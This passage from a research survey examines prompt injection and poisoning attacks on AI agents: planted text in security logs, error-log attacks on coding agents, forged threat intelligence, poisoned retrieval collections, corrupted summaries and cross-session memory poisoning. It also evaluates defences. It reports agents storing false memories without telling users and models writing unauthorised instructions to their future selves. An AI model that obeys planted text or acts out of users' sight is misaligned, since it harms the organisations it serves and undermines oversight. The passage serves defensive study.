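A busy organisation can't rely on this effect, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious events, which are likely to include the attacker's own activity. Lists are also short at small firms and on quiet nights. If the firm with the morning agent added overnight security alerts to its digest, the agent might well receive about ten.

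Average attack success rates ranged from 2.4 percent for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4 percent for Qwen. Emerging Evaluations Project cautions against choosing a model by this rate alone, since the model with the lowest rate may ignore an attacker's instructions only because it is bad at following instructions in general.

The 16.1 percent can't be compared directly with Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6 percent, because a summary that merely played down an attack would have counted as a success in their study but not in this one.

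### Tests on real systems

Neither study used logs from a working company. Real logging software cuts off long entries, rewrites some fields and drops others, so planted text may not survive. *Poisoning the SOC*, which Seymour of Salesforce presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, examined which attacker-controlled fields reach a SIEM in real use and whether text in them can influence the agents that read it.

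In the abstract, Seymour lists hidden attacks, false leads, blocked analysis and unwanted tool calls as possible effects, and promises to separate the realistic from the theoretical. No figures from the work appear to be public as of December 2026, though they would be more useful than another test on artificial logs.

At the same conference, Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, described a triage agent that she built at Microsoft and tested by altering one piece of evidence at a time. A single field under an attacker's control could change the agent's decision. The agent's reasoning remained coherent, so its work would look good to a reviewer who read only its explanation. Wilson recommends watching first for alerts that the agent closes silently, because an unnecessary escalation at least gets a person's attention.

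In a third demonstration at DEF CON, the agents could act on what they read. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the security company Tenet attacked coding agents through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, services that record blocked requests or software errors. Outsiders could trigger entries in these records. When a developer asked an agent to review the entries and fix any problems, the agent changed the internet settings of the developer's company or ran the attacker's software.

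The Cloudflare version worked 90 percent of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than those in the two studies of artificial logs. SC Media doesn't give the number of attempts. Tenet also found at least 48 organisations whose setup might be vulnerable, but reports no real victims.

Tenet said that the three services can't fully solve the problem themselves. An error-recording service has to accept descriptions of errors, and it can't identify which ones an agent will later read as advice. Tenet therefore proposes changes on the agent's side, such as requiring a person to approve every command.

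LevelBlue, a security company, reported that text planted in Windows event logs could manipulate a Microsoft product's summaries. Microsoft decided the problem didn't meet its threshold for immediate repair. That may be reasonable if analysts always check the original log, but people use summaries largely to avoid reading the logs.

### What old models can show about new ones

A test on an old or small model can establish that an injection route exists. Pandey and Bhujang showed that text in a log field can change a model's conclusion, and the logging software that carries the text to the model doesn't change when a new model comes out. Their comparisons between tasks also suggest hypotheses to test on newer models. Summarising gives any model more freedom than choosing a label, so it is a sensible place to look for problems.

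The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple simulation of a model, based on earlier research, and compared it with GPT-4o mini. The simulation predicted that blunt commands would succeed in 92 percent of labelling attempts with no defence, but none succeeded against GPT-4o mini. Using GPT-4o mini's results to predict the percentages for a late-2026 model could be just as wrong, in either direction.

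Newer models aren't automatically safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in more than 41,000 attack runs and found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

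Those rates are lower than most of those for logs, but the competition set a harder task. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal it, whereas a SOC's model fails if it describes an attack too mildly. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that a model's resistance depends on where the planted text appears, so a good result on email or web pages is weak evidence about logs.

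There appears to be no public test of log injection on the strongest models of late 2026. A SOC that wants to use one of these models should test it on its own logs, with and without planted text, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

### False explanations

Planted text in a log can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They caused errors that left a plausible but false explanation and a harmful "fix" in the target's records. The agent accepted the explanation and chose the fix as part of its normal repair work.

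The attacks worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and could evade two commercial prompt injection filters, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's PromptGuard 2. The defence that worked in the tests was to remove text supplied by outsiders from the records before the agent read them. Agents could still diagnose ordinary faults, because the system itself had written most of the useful information.

This remedy suits system errors better than security investigations, because a database fault rarely depends on what a visitor typed, while in many break-ins the visitor's text is the attack. A SOC could remove that text from the records used for routine summaries and keep it for closer investigation.

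### Forged threat intelligence

False threat intelligence can reach a SOC without anyone attacking its computers. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) describes how people on criminal forums offer "stolen" data that is invented or recycled. News outlets and intelligence feeds may repeat the claim before anyone checks it. The paper cites a supposed theft of data on 50 million Europcar users, which the car-hire company called fake. It adds that victims rarely disclose confirmed cases in which an attacker deliberately poisoned an intelligence platform.

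A forged report can cause a false alarm or false reassurance. If it lists a supplier's address as malicious, an automated system may block the supplier. If it describes an attacker's server as harmless, an agent may close the alert that would have exposed the attack.

Shafee and colleagues measured how easily false alarms get through the first stage of a threat intelligence pipeline, where a model decides which texts concern security. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 genuine security posts from Twitter, keeping the style and technical vocabulary but removing any real connection to security. A warning about a software flaw, for example, might become a note about a software upgrade. Three security professionals rejected the unconvincing rewrites, which left 9,734.

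A classifier designed for security posts accepted 97 percent of the fakes. GPT-4o, which had written the fakes, accepted 75 percent, and GPT-5 mini accepted 68 percent. The rates were similar for longer passages based on threat reports. The models seem to have relied largely on how the text looked.

The experiment shows that a text in the right style can get past a relevance filter. In practice a forger has an even easier task, since a false warning about a real product does concern security and should pass the filter. The experiment doesn't show that a model would accept a false statement about a real threat, because the models had to judge only the topic. Bronder's test is better evidence on that point, since Claude Opus 5 often repeated a false record when it had no other source.

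Shafee and colleagues argue that a flood of fakes would waste analysts' time and make them distrust the system, but they didn't measure either effect. The specialised classifier accepted 9,402 fakes. If an analyst spent two minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 313 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. The attacker needs only one request to a language model for each fake. Fortuna, in *When compromised data becomes the invisible weapon*, points out that small teams would suffer most, because they rely on automated feeds to make up for a lack of staff.

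The damage could also last, because some SOCs retrain their classifiers on items that analysts have confirmed. When Shafee and colleagues gradually added the 9,402 fakes to the training data as if they were genuine, the share of real security posts that the classifier recognised fell from 93 to 49 percent. This assumes that analysts would confirm every fake, which seems pessimistic. The professionals in the study knew that the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled real ones.

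### Why filters for instructions don't help

A filter for prompt injection looks for text that gives the model instructions. A forged report can avoid detection because it can consist entirely of ordinary statements, such as that a certain company owns a certain server, with no instructions for the filter to find.

A filter could look for signs of falsehood instead, but the same sentence can be true of one server and false of another, and no model can tell which from the sentence alone. Style is also a poor clue. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh et al., 2025) cites research in which people, whatever their background, could not distinguish machine-written threat intelligence from the real thing.

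Like support tickets, genuine warnings are full of instructions, such as "install this update" or "block this address", so a stricter filter would block useful reports.

### Checking one source against another

The alternative is to look for corroboration, meaning support from a source the suspected forger doesn't control. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting a false statement into any one source, the chance of getting it into two unrelated sources is 0.25 percent (0.05²). But if the second source copies the first, the chance is still 5 percent.

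Counting reports is a bad way to corroborate a claim, because one person can write ten blog posts and a feed that combines other feeds adds no new evidence. Such repetition can easily mislead agents. Zhang and colleagues found that false posts convinced agents more when users appeared to agree. Fortuna suggests treating an indicator as suspicious if it appears in many places at once without a clear origin.

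It can also be hard to tell whether two reports are about the same attackers. Security companies name groups differently, so "APT29", "Cozy Bear" and "Nobelium" all refer to one group, as *CTIConnect* notes. An agent that doesn't know the names are equivalent could overlook a second source that supports the first.

Jia and colleagues tried to automate part of the work by scoring each document's credibility. They adapted PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. In simplified notation, the basic score is:

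α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β · Σ s(c, d) · α(c)

Here α(d) is the authority of document d, n is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. The sum covers every document c that cites d, and s(c, d) is the share of c's citations that go to d, weighted by strength. A document gains authority when authoritative documents cite it. Threat reports seldom cite each other formally, so a language model judges whether a later report continues the discussion in an earlier one, and the system counts that as a citation. The final score also depends on the document's age and its authors' earlier work.

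The researchers tested this on about 300 excerpts from articles and threat reports, with ten false passages added for each of five questions. The model answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search had retrieved only false passages. In another test, one invented blog post described an attacker's domain as harmless. The model repeated this claim without the scores, but replied that it had no reliable information when it had them.

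Jia and colleagues acknowledge that five questions are too few to establish a success rate. They also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the scores. An attacker who knew could publish documents that support each other, or impersonate a trusted author. The model that infers the citations has to read the untrusted text, so it might be open to manipulation too.

The most serious drawback is that genuine news can get a low score. The first report of a new attack has nothing to support it yet, and a researcher without an established reputation would score as low as a forger. Jia and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Shafee and colleagues cite a study that found relevant Twitter posts up to 148 days before the official US vulnerability database listed the flaw. A SOC that ignored every uncorroborated report would lose much of that lead time.

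The organisation's own measurements are often the best second source. If a report calls a server harmless, the SOC can check how much data the organisation's computers have sent there and when the connections began. An outsider can't easily change the network equipment's count of outgoing data, as they could the name in a browser field. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends such independent measurements, and comparisons between different kinds of record, as the control for manipulated data.

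An agent making these checks must not treat a search that finds no sign of an attack as proof that none occurred, because the search may have covered the wrong hours or the wrong machine. The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests closed many real alerts because their searches found nothing.

The amount of corroboration needed can depend on the action the agent is about to take. One unconfirmed post is enough reason to show an analyst a possible new threat, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes. Blocking an address can interrupt the business, and Fortuna would have a person check the evidence first. Closing an alert needs the strongest support. Pandey and Bhujang would make the model cite the fields behind any finding that an event was harmless, and an agent could go further by accepting only fields that the visitor could not have written.

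## Poisoned retrieval, summaries and memory

A forged threat report that has no effect on the day it arrives may still affect an agent months later, because many pipelines keep what they collect. An agent working on something else may find the report in a search, read another agent's summary of it, or retrieve a note it saved about it, and by then nobody is likely to remember where the report's claims came from.

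### How a stored passage reaches an answer

When a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline stores a document, it first cuts the document into passages, often of about 100 words each. A small neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder has learned to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects, so a ticket about failed logins gets a vector close to that of an article about resetting passwords, even if the two share few words.

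An encoder also turns each question into a vector, and a program called a retriever compares it with the stored ones. In simplified notation, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, define the score of a text T for a question Q as:

S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and texts, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The retriever fetches the k texts with the highest scores, where k is usually small, such as 3, 5 or 10. The model then receives the question and these texts and writes an answer. The score measures only how close a text is to the question, so a stranger's false text can score as high as a true one written by the firm's own engineers.

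A false text therefore changes an answer only if the retriever fetches it and the model then prefers it to the other texts and to its own knowledge. The attack success rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changed | retrieved)

Korn (2026) measured both factors in *Architecture Matters*. For each of 921 factual questions, Korn added one false passage in ordinary encyclopaedic prose to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini answered from the ten passages that scored highest. The retriever fetched the false passage for about 61.5 percent of the questions. When it did, the model gave the false answer 52.1 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 32 percent, and the model gave the false answer to 32.8 percent of all the questions. The difference arises because the model gave the same false answer to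 a few questions without seeing the false passage.

Halving either factor would halve the success rate. A defence can therefore make the system less likely to retrieve the false passage or make the model less likely to rely on it. Modest reductions in both may help as much as a large reduction in one.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

Zou and colleagues introduced the first attack of this kind in February 2024. They chose 100 questions from each of three datasets. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and planted five passages that supported it. They report a success rate of 90 percent. On the same Wikipedia collection that Korn later used, the language model PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions.

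The size of the collection gave almost no protection, even with only five poisoned passages among 2.68 million, because the model receives only the few passages that score highest for a given question. Getting text into such a collection may not be very hard either. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.

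The success rate reached 97 percent largely because Zou and colleagues planted five false passages for each question and the retriever fetched only five. On average, about 4.8 of the five passages the model received were false. A person given five documents that nearly all agreed would probably repeat what they said too. When the researchers had the retriever fetch more than five passages, genuine ones came in alongside the false ones and the success rate fell.

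*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a harder case, allowing the attacker only one passage per question. The two versions of its attack succeeded 95 and 97 percent of the time on the Wikipedia questions, according to Korn. Korn then tried one version on GPT-5-mini, with ten passages per question. The attack's passages are written both to score highly in retrieval and to persuade the model, and the retriever fetched them almost every time. The model gave the false answer to 83 percent of the questions, compared with 32.8 percent for the ordinary false passages.

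Most of that increase, about 31 points, came from the engineered passages being more convincing. Better retrieval alone would have added about 19 points, assuming the retriever fetched every ordinary false passage and the model still accepted 52.1 percent of them.

Korn also tested three designs, all using GPT-5-mini, that do more than answer from a single search. In the first, an agent could search repeatedly and look for confirmation. In the second, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer. In the third, a "recursive" design, the model wrote small programs to search and compare whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages in all.

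| Design | Ordinary false passage retrieved | False answer when retrieved | False answer overall | False answer overall, engineered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Repeated search | 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Debate | 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Recursive | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

The recursive design came across the ordinary false passage more often than the other designs because it read so much, but the passage seldom changed its answer. Korn could not tell whether the careful comparison helped or whether one false passage had little influence among 2,600. The debate results are hard to interpret because the debate version failed to answer 41.4 percent of the questions even with no false passage in the collection.

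None of the designs was good at warning the user. The single-search system gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5 percent of cases under the engineered attack, and the debating models did so in at most 21.6 percent. The true figures are probably about half as high, because the grading model counted such warnings about twice as often as human reviewers did.

All these rates come from questions for which the retriever could find a correct passage, because Korn discarded the rest. A firm's own files often cover a subject less fully than Wikipedia does. If the morning agent looks up a supplier's delivery terms, there may be only one document, and if it were false, nothing would contradict it. Bronder's test, in which Claude Opus 5 often repeated a lone false record, is closer to that situation.

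Other features of working systems weaken the early attacks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that a pipeline may cut a planted text in two when it divides a document into passages, and that users rarely word a question exactly as the attacker expected. Rewording the question was enough to make existing attacks 40 to 50 percent less effective. Varied wording protects a scheduled agent less than a person, because the agent may ask the same question in the same words every morning, although an outsider would still have to guess those words.

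Hu and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions that recovered most of the lost success rate. It succeeded on 88 percent of questions against a system running Llama 3 8B, compared with 54 percent for the best older attack, and rewording lowered its success by only 7 percent. It succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time across several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system fetched only three passages per question, so the planted one made up a third of what the model read.

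An attack's strength also depends on the model. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five single-passage attacks on eight models from four companies and found that none was the strongest on every model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that a collection's subject matter deserves the same attention, because it affects how easily a defence can spot a planted text. An operator who tests one attack on one model with a public set of trivia questions therefore learns little about how attacks would work on the firm's own files.

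The early figures have held up only for a well-prepared attacker who knows the question in advance and faces a simple pipeline. An ordinary false document misled the same pipeline about a third of the time, and it misled an agent that could search again about a ninth of the time. These lower rates also better estimate how often honest mistakes, such as an outdated price list that nobody deleted, would mislead a system.

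### Comparing one passage with another

A system could take a majority vote among the passages it retrieves. RobustRAG, one of the best-known defences, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of any single false passage. TrustRAG filters out suspicious-looking passages and tries to resolve conflicts among the rest.

Such defences usually come with a figure for the attacks they prevent. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, argue that this leaves out the harm a defence can do. For each question they collected four answers, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence. They then calculated:

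N = P − J

P is the share of questions on which the defence removed the attacker's answer, J is the share on which the attacker's answer appeared only with the defence on, and N is the net improvement. Reporting only P can make a useless defence look good. With one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the net improvement was zero.

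That result is misleading because the researchers first used software that searched for the attacker's answer anywhere in a response. The software counted a response as a successful attack even if it quoted the false claim only to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses themselves, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. They also had another language model judge whether each response endorsed the false answer.

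| Defence, with one planted passage | Responses containing the false answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| TrustRAG | 60 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| An instruction to be wary of unreliable evidence | 72 of 100 | 61 of 100 |

By the better measure, TrustRAG prevented about two thirds of the failures. The judge was uncertain about roughly ten responses in each of the first two rows, so the benefit could be somewhat larger or smaller. On a second set of questions, the ranking of two defences depended on the measure. More responses contained the false answer with TrustRAG than with a method adapted from RobustRAG (46 against 42), but far fewer endorsed it (7 against 20).

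Telling the model to be careful made the results worse on both sets of questions. The main tests used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might make better use of the advice. But a warning in the prompt is often the first thing a builder tries, and without testing it, they wouldn't notice that it had backfired.

Comparison also depends on most of the passages being genuine. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. With one planted passage, it caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the false answer. With five it caught none, presumably because all the passages were false and so none stood out. TrustRAG did better, reducing the number of responses with the false answer from 96 to 32. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) also tests attacks in which the planted passages support each other.

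The extra work costs money because a system that answers from ten passages separately has to run the model at least ten times per question. Korn's debating models used 259 of the experiment's 359 hours of computing, partly because they took turns instead of working in parallel. A firm might accept that cost for a payment decision but not for a line in a digest.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a customer files a ticket with the morning agent's firm, saying that a forum post claims the firm's payment provider has lost some card numbers. The digest might omit the ticket, which would be a serious mistake if the post were true. It might instead say only that the payment provider has lost card numbers, which is shorter and reads better but leaves out that the claim is unconfirmed and came from a customer citing a forum post.

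A summary can also relay an instruction. If the ticket contains a request addressed to AI systems, the model may copy the request into the digest without acting on it. An agent that later reads the digest then receives the request in a document that the firm's own software wrote.

That agent has good reasons to trust the digest more than it would have trusted the ticket, because the digest comes from a colleague's system, follows the usual format and doesn't mention a stranger. A summary is useful because it leaves out the original's odd phrasing and irrelevant detail, but these might have made a reader suspicious. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role largely by its style, which suggests that they would give the tidier version more authority.

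Some indirect evidence supports this. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, found that false entries did more damage when they came from a tool or another agent than when they came from the user. However, messages between agents are not always summaries. A more direct experiment would give one agent a false email and another agent a summary of the same email, then compare how often each acted on it.

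Summaries can also create false agreement. The digest might repeat the forum post, the agent might open a ticket about it, and a colleague's agent might reply to the ticket. The firm would then have three internal documents about the lost card numbers. A retriever could fetch all three when someone asks about the payment provider, and a defence that compares passages would count them as three sources for a claim that came from one anonymous source.

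There is little evidence that attackers have produced false email summaries. Barracuda found phishing emails that attempted this, but it didn't show any resulting summary. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in emails can make assistants write false and potentially dangerous summaries, but it doesn't identify the assistants, the people who tested them or any victim.

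ClawBeat's report is also a small example of the problem. It is an AI-generated summary of an article in Dark Reading, a security news site, and it calls the technique "novel", although Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 how injected instructions can distort a summary. Readers have to go to the article to find out what was tested, but an agent collecting security news might store the summary without opening the article.

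The web and log trials leave little doubt that such attacks are possible, but their success rates differed greatly, and no one appears to have published a rate for a commercial email assistant.

Agents also summarise their own work, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its earlier conversation with a summary and continues from there. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how this compression can make an agent lose its instructions. If a user said at the start that the agent must never send mail without asking, and the summary omits that rule, the agent will continue without it. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found models in training that had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries, and that these instructions could carry over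 into a later stage of the same task.

The summaries in these systems went wrong without an outside attack. A sentence planted in an email could also corrupt a summary, because the agent condenses everything it has read together with what the user said, and the summary may no longer show which parts came from the user.

### Memory across sessions

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. OpenClaw stores its notes as text files, while other agents use a database and search it much as they would a document collection. At the start of a task, the software gives the model some of these notes along with the user's request. During the task, the model can add, change or delete notes.

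A retrieved email still looks like an email, but a note in an agent's memory is in the agent's own words and is stored alongside facts the user really did supply. If the agent has noted that invoices go to a certain address, it has no obvious reason to check where that information came from.

A false note can also affect the agent's work every time it is relevant, whereas an injected instruction in an email can usually do so only once, when the agent reads the email. If a note had an independent 10 percent chance of changing each task it was relevant to, it would have about an 88 percent chance of changing at least one of 20 such tasks (1 − 0.9²⁰).

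Businesses have already tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The prompts typically lay behind a button that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. It asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

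All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website help explain the variety of companies. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get noticed by AI. Khodayari and colleagues found the same commercial motive behind instructions on ordinary web pages. An instruction on a page affects one summary, but a planted memory could affect advice for months.

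Even a model that perfectly distinguished its user from outsiders would not have been protected, because the request arrived as the user's own message. The user had agreed to a summary and didn't know about the rest of the request. But the method needs a click, so it doesn't work on an unattended agent. Microsoft notes that instructions in documents, emails and web pages can also alter an assistant's memory without a button, but the campaign it found did not rely on them.

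Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence that they have succeeded. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants stored the recommendation or how many users later received biased advice. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

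An assistant that has marked a website as trustworthy might also trust strangers' comments and forum posts on it, a problem the companies may not have intended.

### One email, a later session

Early experiments on memory poisoning were run under conditions that favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an influential attack that stored false entries more than 95 percent of the time and succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. The attacker could talk to the agent directly, which a stranger usually can't do with someone else's assistant. In April 2026, Chu's survey found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions.

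Several studies have since filled the gap. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five kinds of agent on four models in a simulated office, where the attacker could only send messages. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves it, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The agents stored about 98 percent of the false memories, and about 60 percent later affected the agent. If the second figure is a share of the stored memories, about 59 percent of the attacks succeeded overall (0.98 × 0.60).

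Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their attacker could send only one email, which arrived through a real mail server among ordinary messages, and got no feedback about what the agent did with it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of this, and later acted on it in a new session. In 56 test cases, emails prepared for the purpose succeeded 49 times (87.5 percent) against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 40 times (71.4 percent) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6.

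| Study | Who or what supplied the false memory | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | An outsider's message | The agent stored it | About 98% |
| Torres and colleagues | An outsider's message | It later affected the agent | About 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email | The agent stored it, kept quiet and later acted on it | 71.4% to 87.5% |
| *MemPoison* | Users, tools and other agents | The answer moved towards the attacker's goal | 55% to 67% |

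The rates in this table measure different things, so they don't show that one agent is safer than another. They do all show that attacks on memory work well without direct access to the agent. In this respect the early memory figures have held up better than the early retrieval figures, which dropped sharply for several attacks once the tests became more realistic. This may be because a planted document has to compete with genuine ones for a place among the top few results, while an agent told to deal with the inbox will read every email in it.

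Users may not notice when an assistant stores a new memory, even if it normally explains what it is doing. Zhang and colleagues assume that users see the agent's replies but not its internal steps, and that they don't routinely read its stored notes. Both assumptions seem fair for most people. A background check may not produce a reply in which the agent could mention the change. The morning agent does write a daily digest, but nobody would expect it to list new memories.

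All of these were laboratory tests with carefully prepared attackers. Zhang and colleagues compared their emails with seven other attacks, none of which reliably met all three of their conditions. A casual attacker would probably do much worse than 87.5 percent.

### Controlling what an agent writes down

False memories can get past a filter that looks for instructions, as forged threat intelligence can. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, to test attacks that look like valid facts, policies or past experiences, and found that existing defences against prompt injection failed to stop them.

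The researchers therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to store instead of what it is about to read. Software can then check whether the agent should store that kind of information, which is much easier than checking whether the information is true. The morning agent might need to store which tickets are open and which items it has already reported. It doesn't need to store bank details, email addresses or rules about whom to trust, because the firm already keeps those in systems that its staff control.

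Torres and colleagues built a defence that combines a policy, with three levels of strictness, on what the agent may save and a screen that checks each memory before the model uses it and removes any that contain hidden instructions. Together they greatly reduced the success of the researchers' own attack while making the agent only slightly less useful. A different attacker, especially one who knew about the policy, might do better against the defence.

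Cleaning up stored memories has helped in other tests, though less completely. In *MemPoison*, a published clean-up method reduced the share of answers that moved towards the attacker's goal to 27 percent. That share varied with the difficulty of the attack, from 8 percent at the easiest level to 37 percent at the hardest. The agent still completed 93 percent of tasks correctly when no attack was under way. Zhang and colleagues report that their emails remained effective against input checks, defences within the model and defences in the surrounding system.

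Microsoft advises users of AI assistants to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the memory from time to time. This works for a personal assistant with 30 short notes about its owner's preferences. An agent that handles a company's mail may write that many in a day, and a note that a supplier has moved offices looks ordinary to someone who has never dealt with the supplier.

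Finding and deleting the false note may not be enough either, because the agent uses its notes in later work and writes new notes about the results. A false address could by then have spread into a contact list, a record of a completed task and a summary of the week. Unless the operator can tell which notes came from which email, the only safe repair may be to erase everything the agent has written since the email arrived.

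## Filters and model training

Three kinds of defence aim to make an agent ignore a planted email, so that nobody has to erase its notes afterwards. Classifiers screen text before the model reads it, training teaches the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything it finds in data, and run-time checks examine each tool call before the software carries it out.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which some of the material an agent reads contains planted instructions. It used four fixed attacks, standard texts that stay the same whatever the defence does. The models it used date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the exact rates.

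### Screening incoming text

A prompt injection classifier is typically a small model trained on examples of injected and ordinary text. It scores each incoming item, and the pipeline withholds items that score above a threshold. An operator can add one to an existing agent without changing anything else, and it costs little to run.

Classifiers miss some attacks. Microsoft's classifier failed to detect the EchoLeak email, and the false error explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted got past two commercial filters. Classifiers also block harmless text, a problem that gets less attention. The table gives He and colleagues' results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the four attacks. PromptGuard, PI Detector and PIGuard are trained classifiers, while PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model to find injected instructions and remove them.

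| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| PromptGuard | 40.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| PI Detector | 32.6% | 15.6% | 3.6% |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 51.6% | 0.5% |

PIGuard stopped almost every attack, but the agent got over a third less work done when there was no attack, presumably because PIGuard withheld ordinary text that the agent needed. The agent finished faster with PIGuard than with no defence (6.7 seconds against 11.5) because it had less to read. PromptArmor did much better on both counts. He et al. suspect that the standard attacks were already in the training data of general-purpose models, in which case PromptArmor might do worse against new ones.

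False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 items a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a filter catches 90 percent of hostile items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would catch 9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one flagged item in 112 would be a real attack. For even half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless item in 11,000.

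If the company discarded everything the filter flagged, it would lose about 1,000 genuine messages a day. If people checked the flagged messages instead, at a minute each, the work would take nearly 17 hours a day.

Real pipelines may face even fewer attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000, and Google needed both a model and human reviewers to remove the false matches from its scan. A filter might also flag far more than 1 percent of support tickets and threat reports, because so many contain legitimate instructions.

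### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers teach the instruction hierarchy by example. They take an ordinary task, such as summarising a product review, and plant a conflicting instruction in the review. A method called SecAlign pairs an answer that summarises the review with one that obeys the planted instruction. Training on many such pairs makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. An earlier method, StruQ, uses only the first kind of answer.

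Training of this kind gives the model a preference, which may be weaker for text unlike the examples.

StruQ and SecAlign both stopped the two strongest fixed attacks on Llama 3 8B, which had succeeded in 11 and 17 percent of cases. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 35 percent to 18 percent with StruQ and 24 percent with SecAlign. The test was small, and these percentages are consistent with 12, 6 and 8 completed tasks out of 34.

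On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of SecAlign reduced the success of the same two attacks from about 20 percent to 0.8 percent and raised task completion from 60 to 78 percent. He and colleagues examined the improvement and found that the original model often made small errors in the format of its tool calls, such as leaving out a closing bracket, so the software couldn't run them. The training fixed many of these errors. The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether security training would reduce task completion in a model that already formats its calls correctly.

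Developers already train commercial models against injections, and this training seems to work best against familiar attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added defence followed the best-known attack in 1.5 percent of cases and two less familiar ones in 33 percent. He et al. think developers have used the well-known attack texts as training examples. Ye et al. reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models.

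### Checking why the agent acts

He and colleagues' own defence, AttriGuard, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It checks whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the outside text had less power to direct it. The researchers call the difference the "control effect" of the text on a tool call c, which in simplified notation is:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes call c after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability after it reads a version that has the same facts but cannot steer the agent. If the call follows from the user's request, the two probabilities are similar and the control effect is near zero. If a planted instruction caused the call, p₀(c) is much lower than p(c) and the control effect is large.

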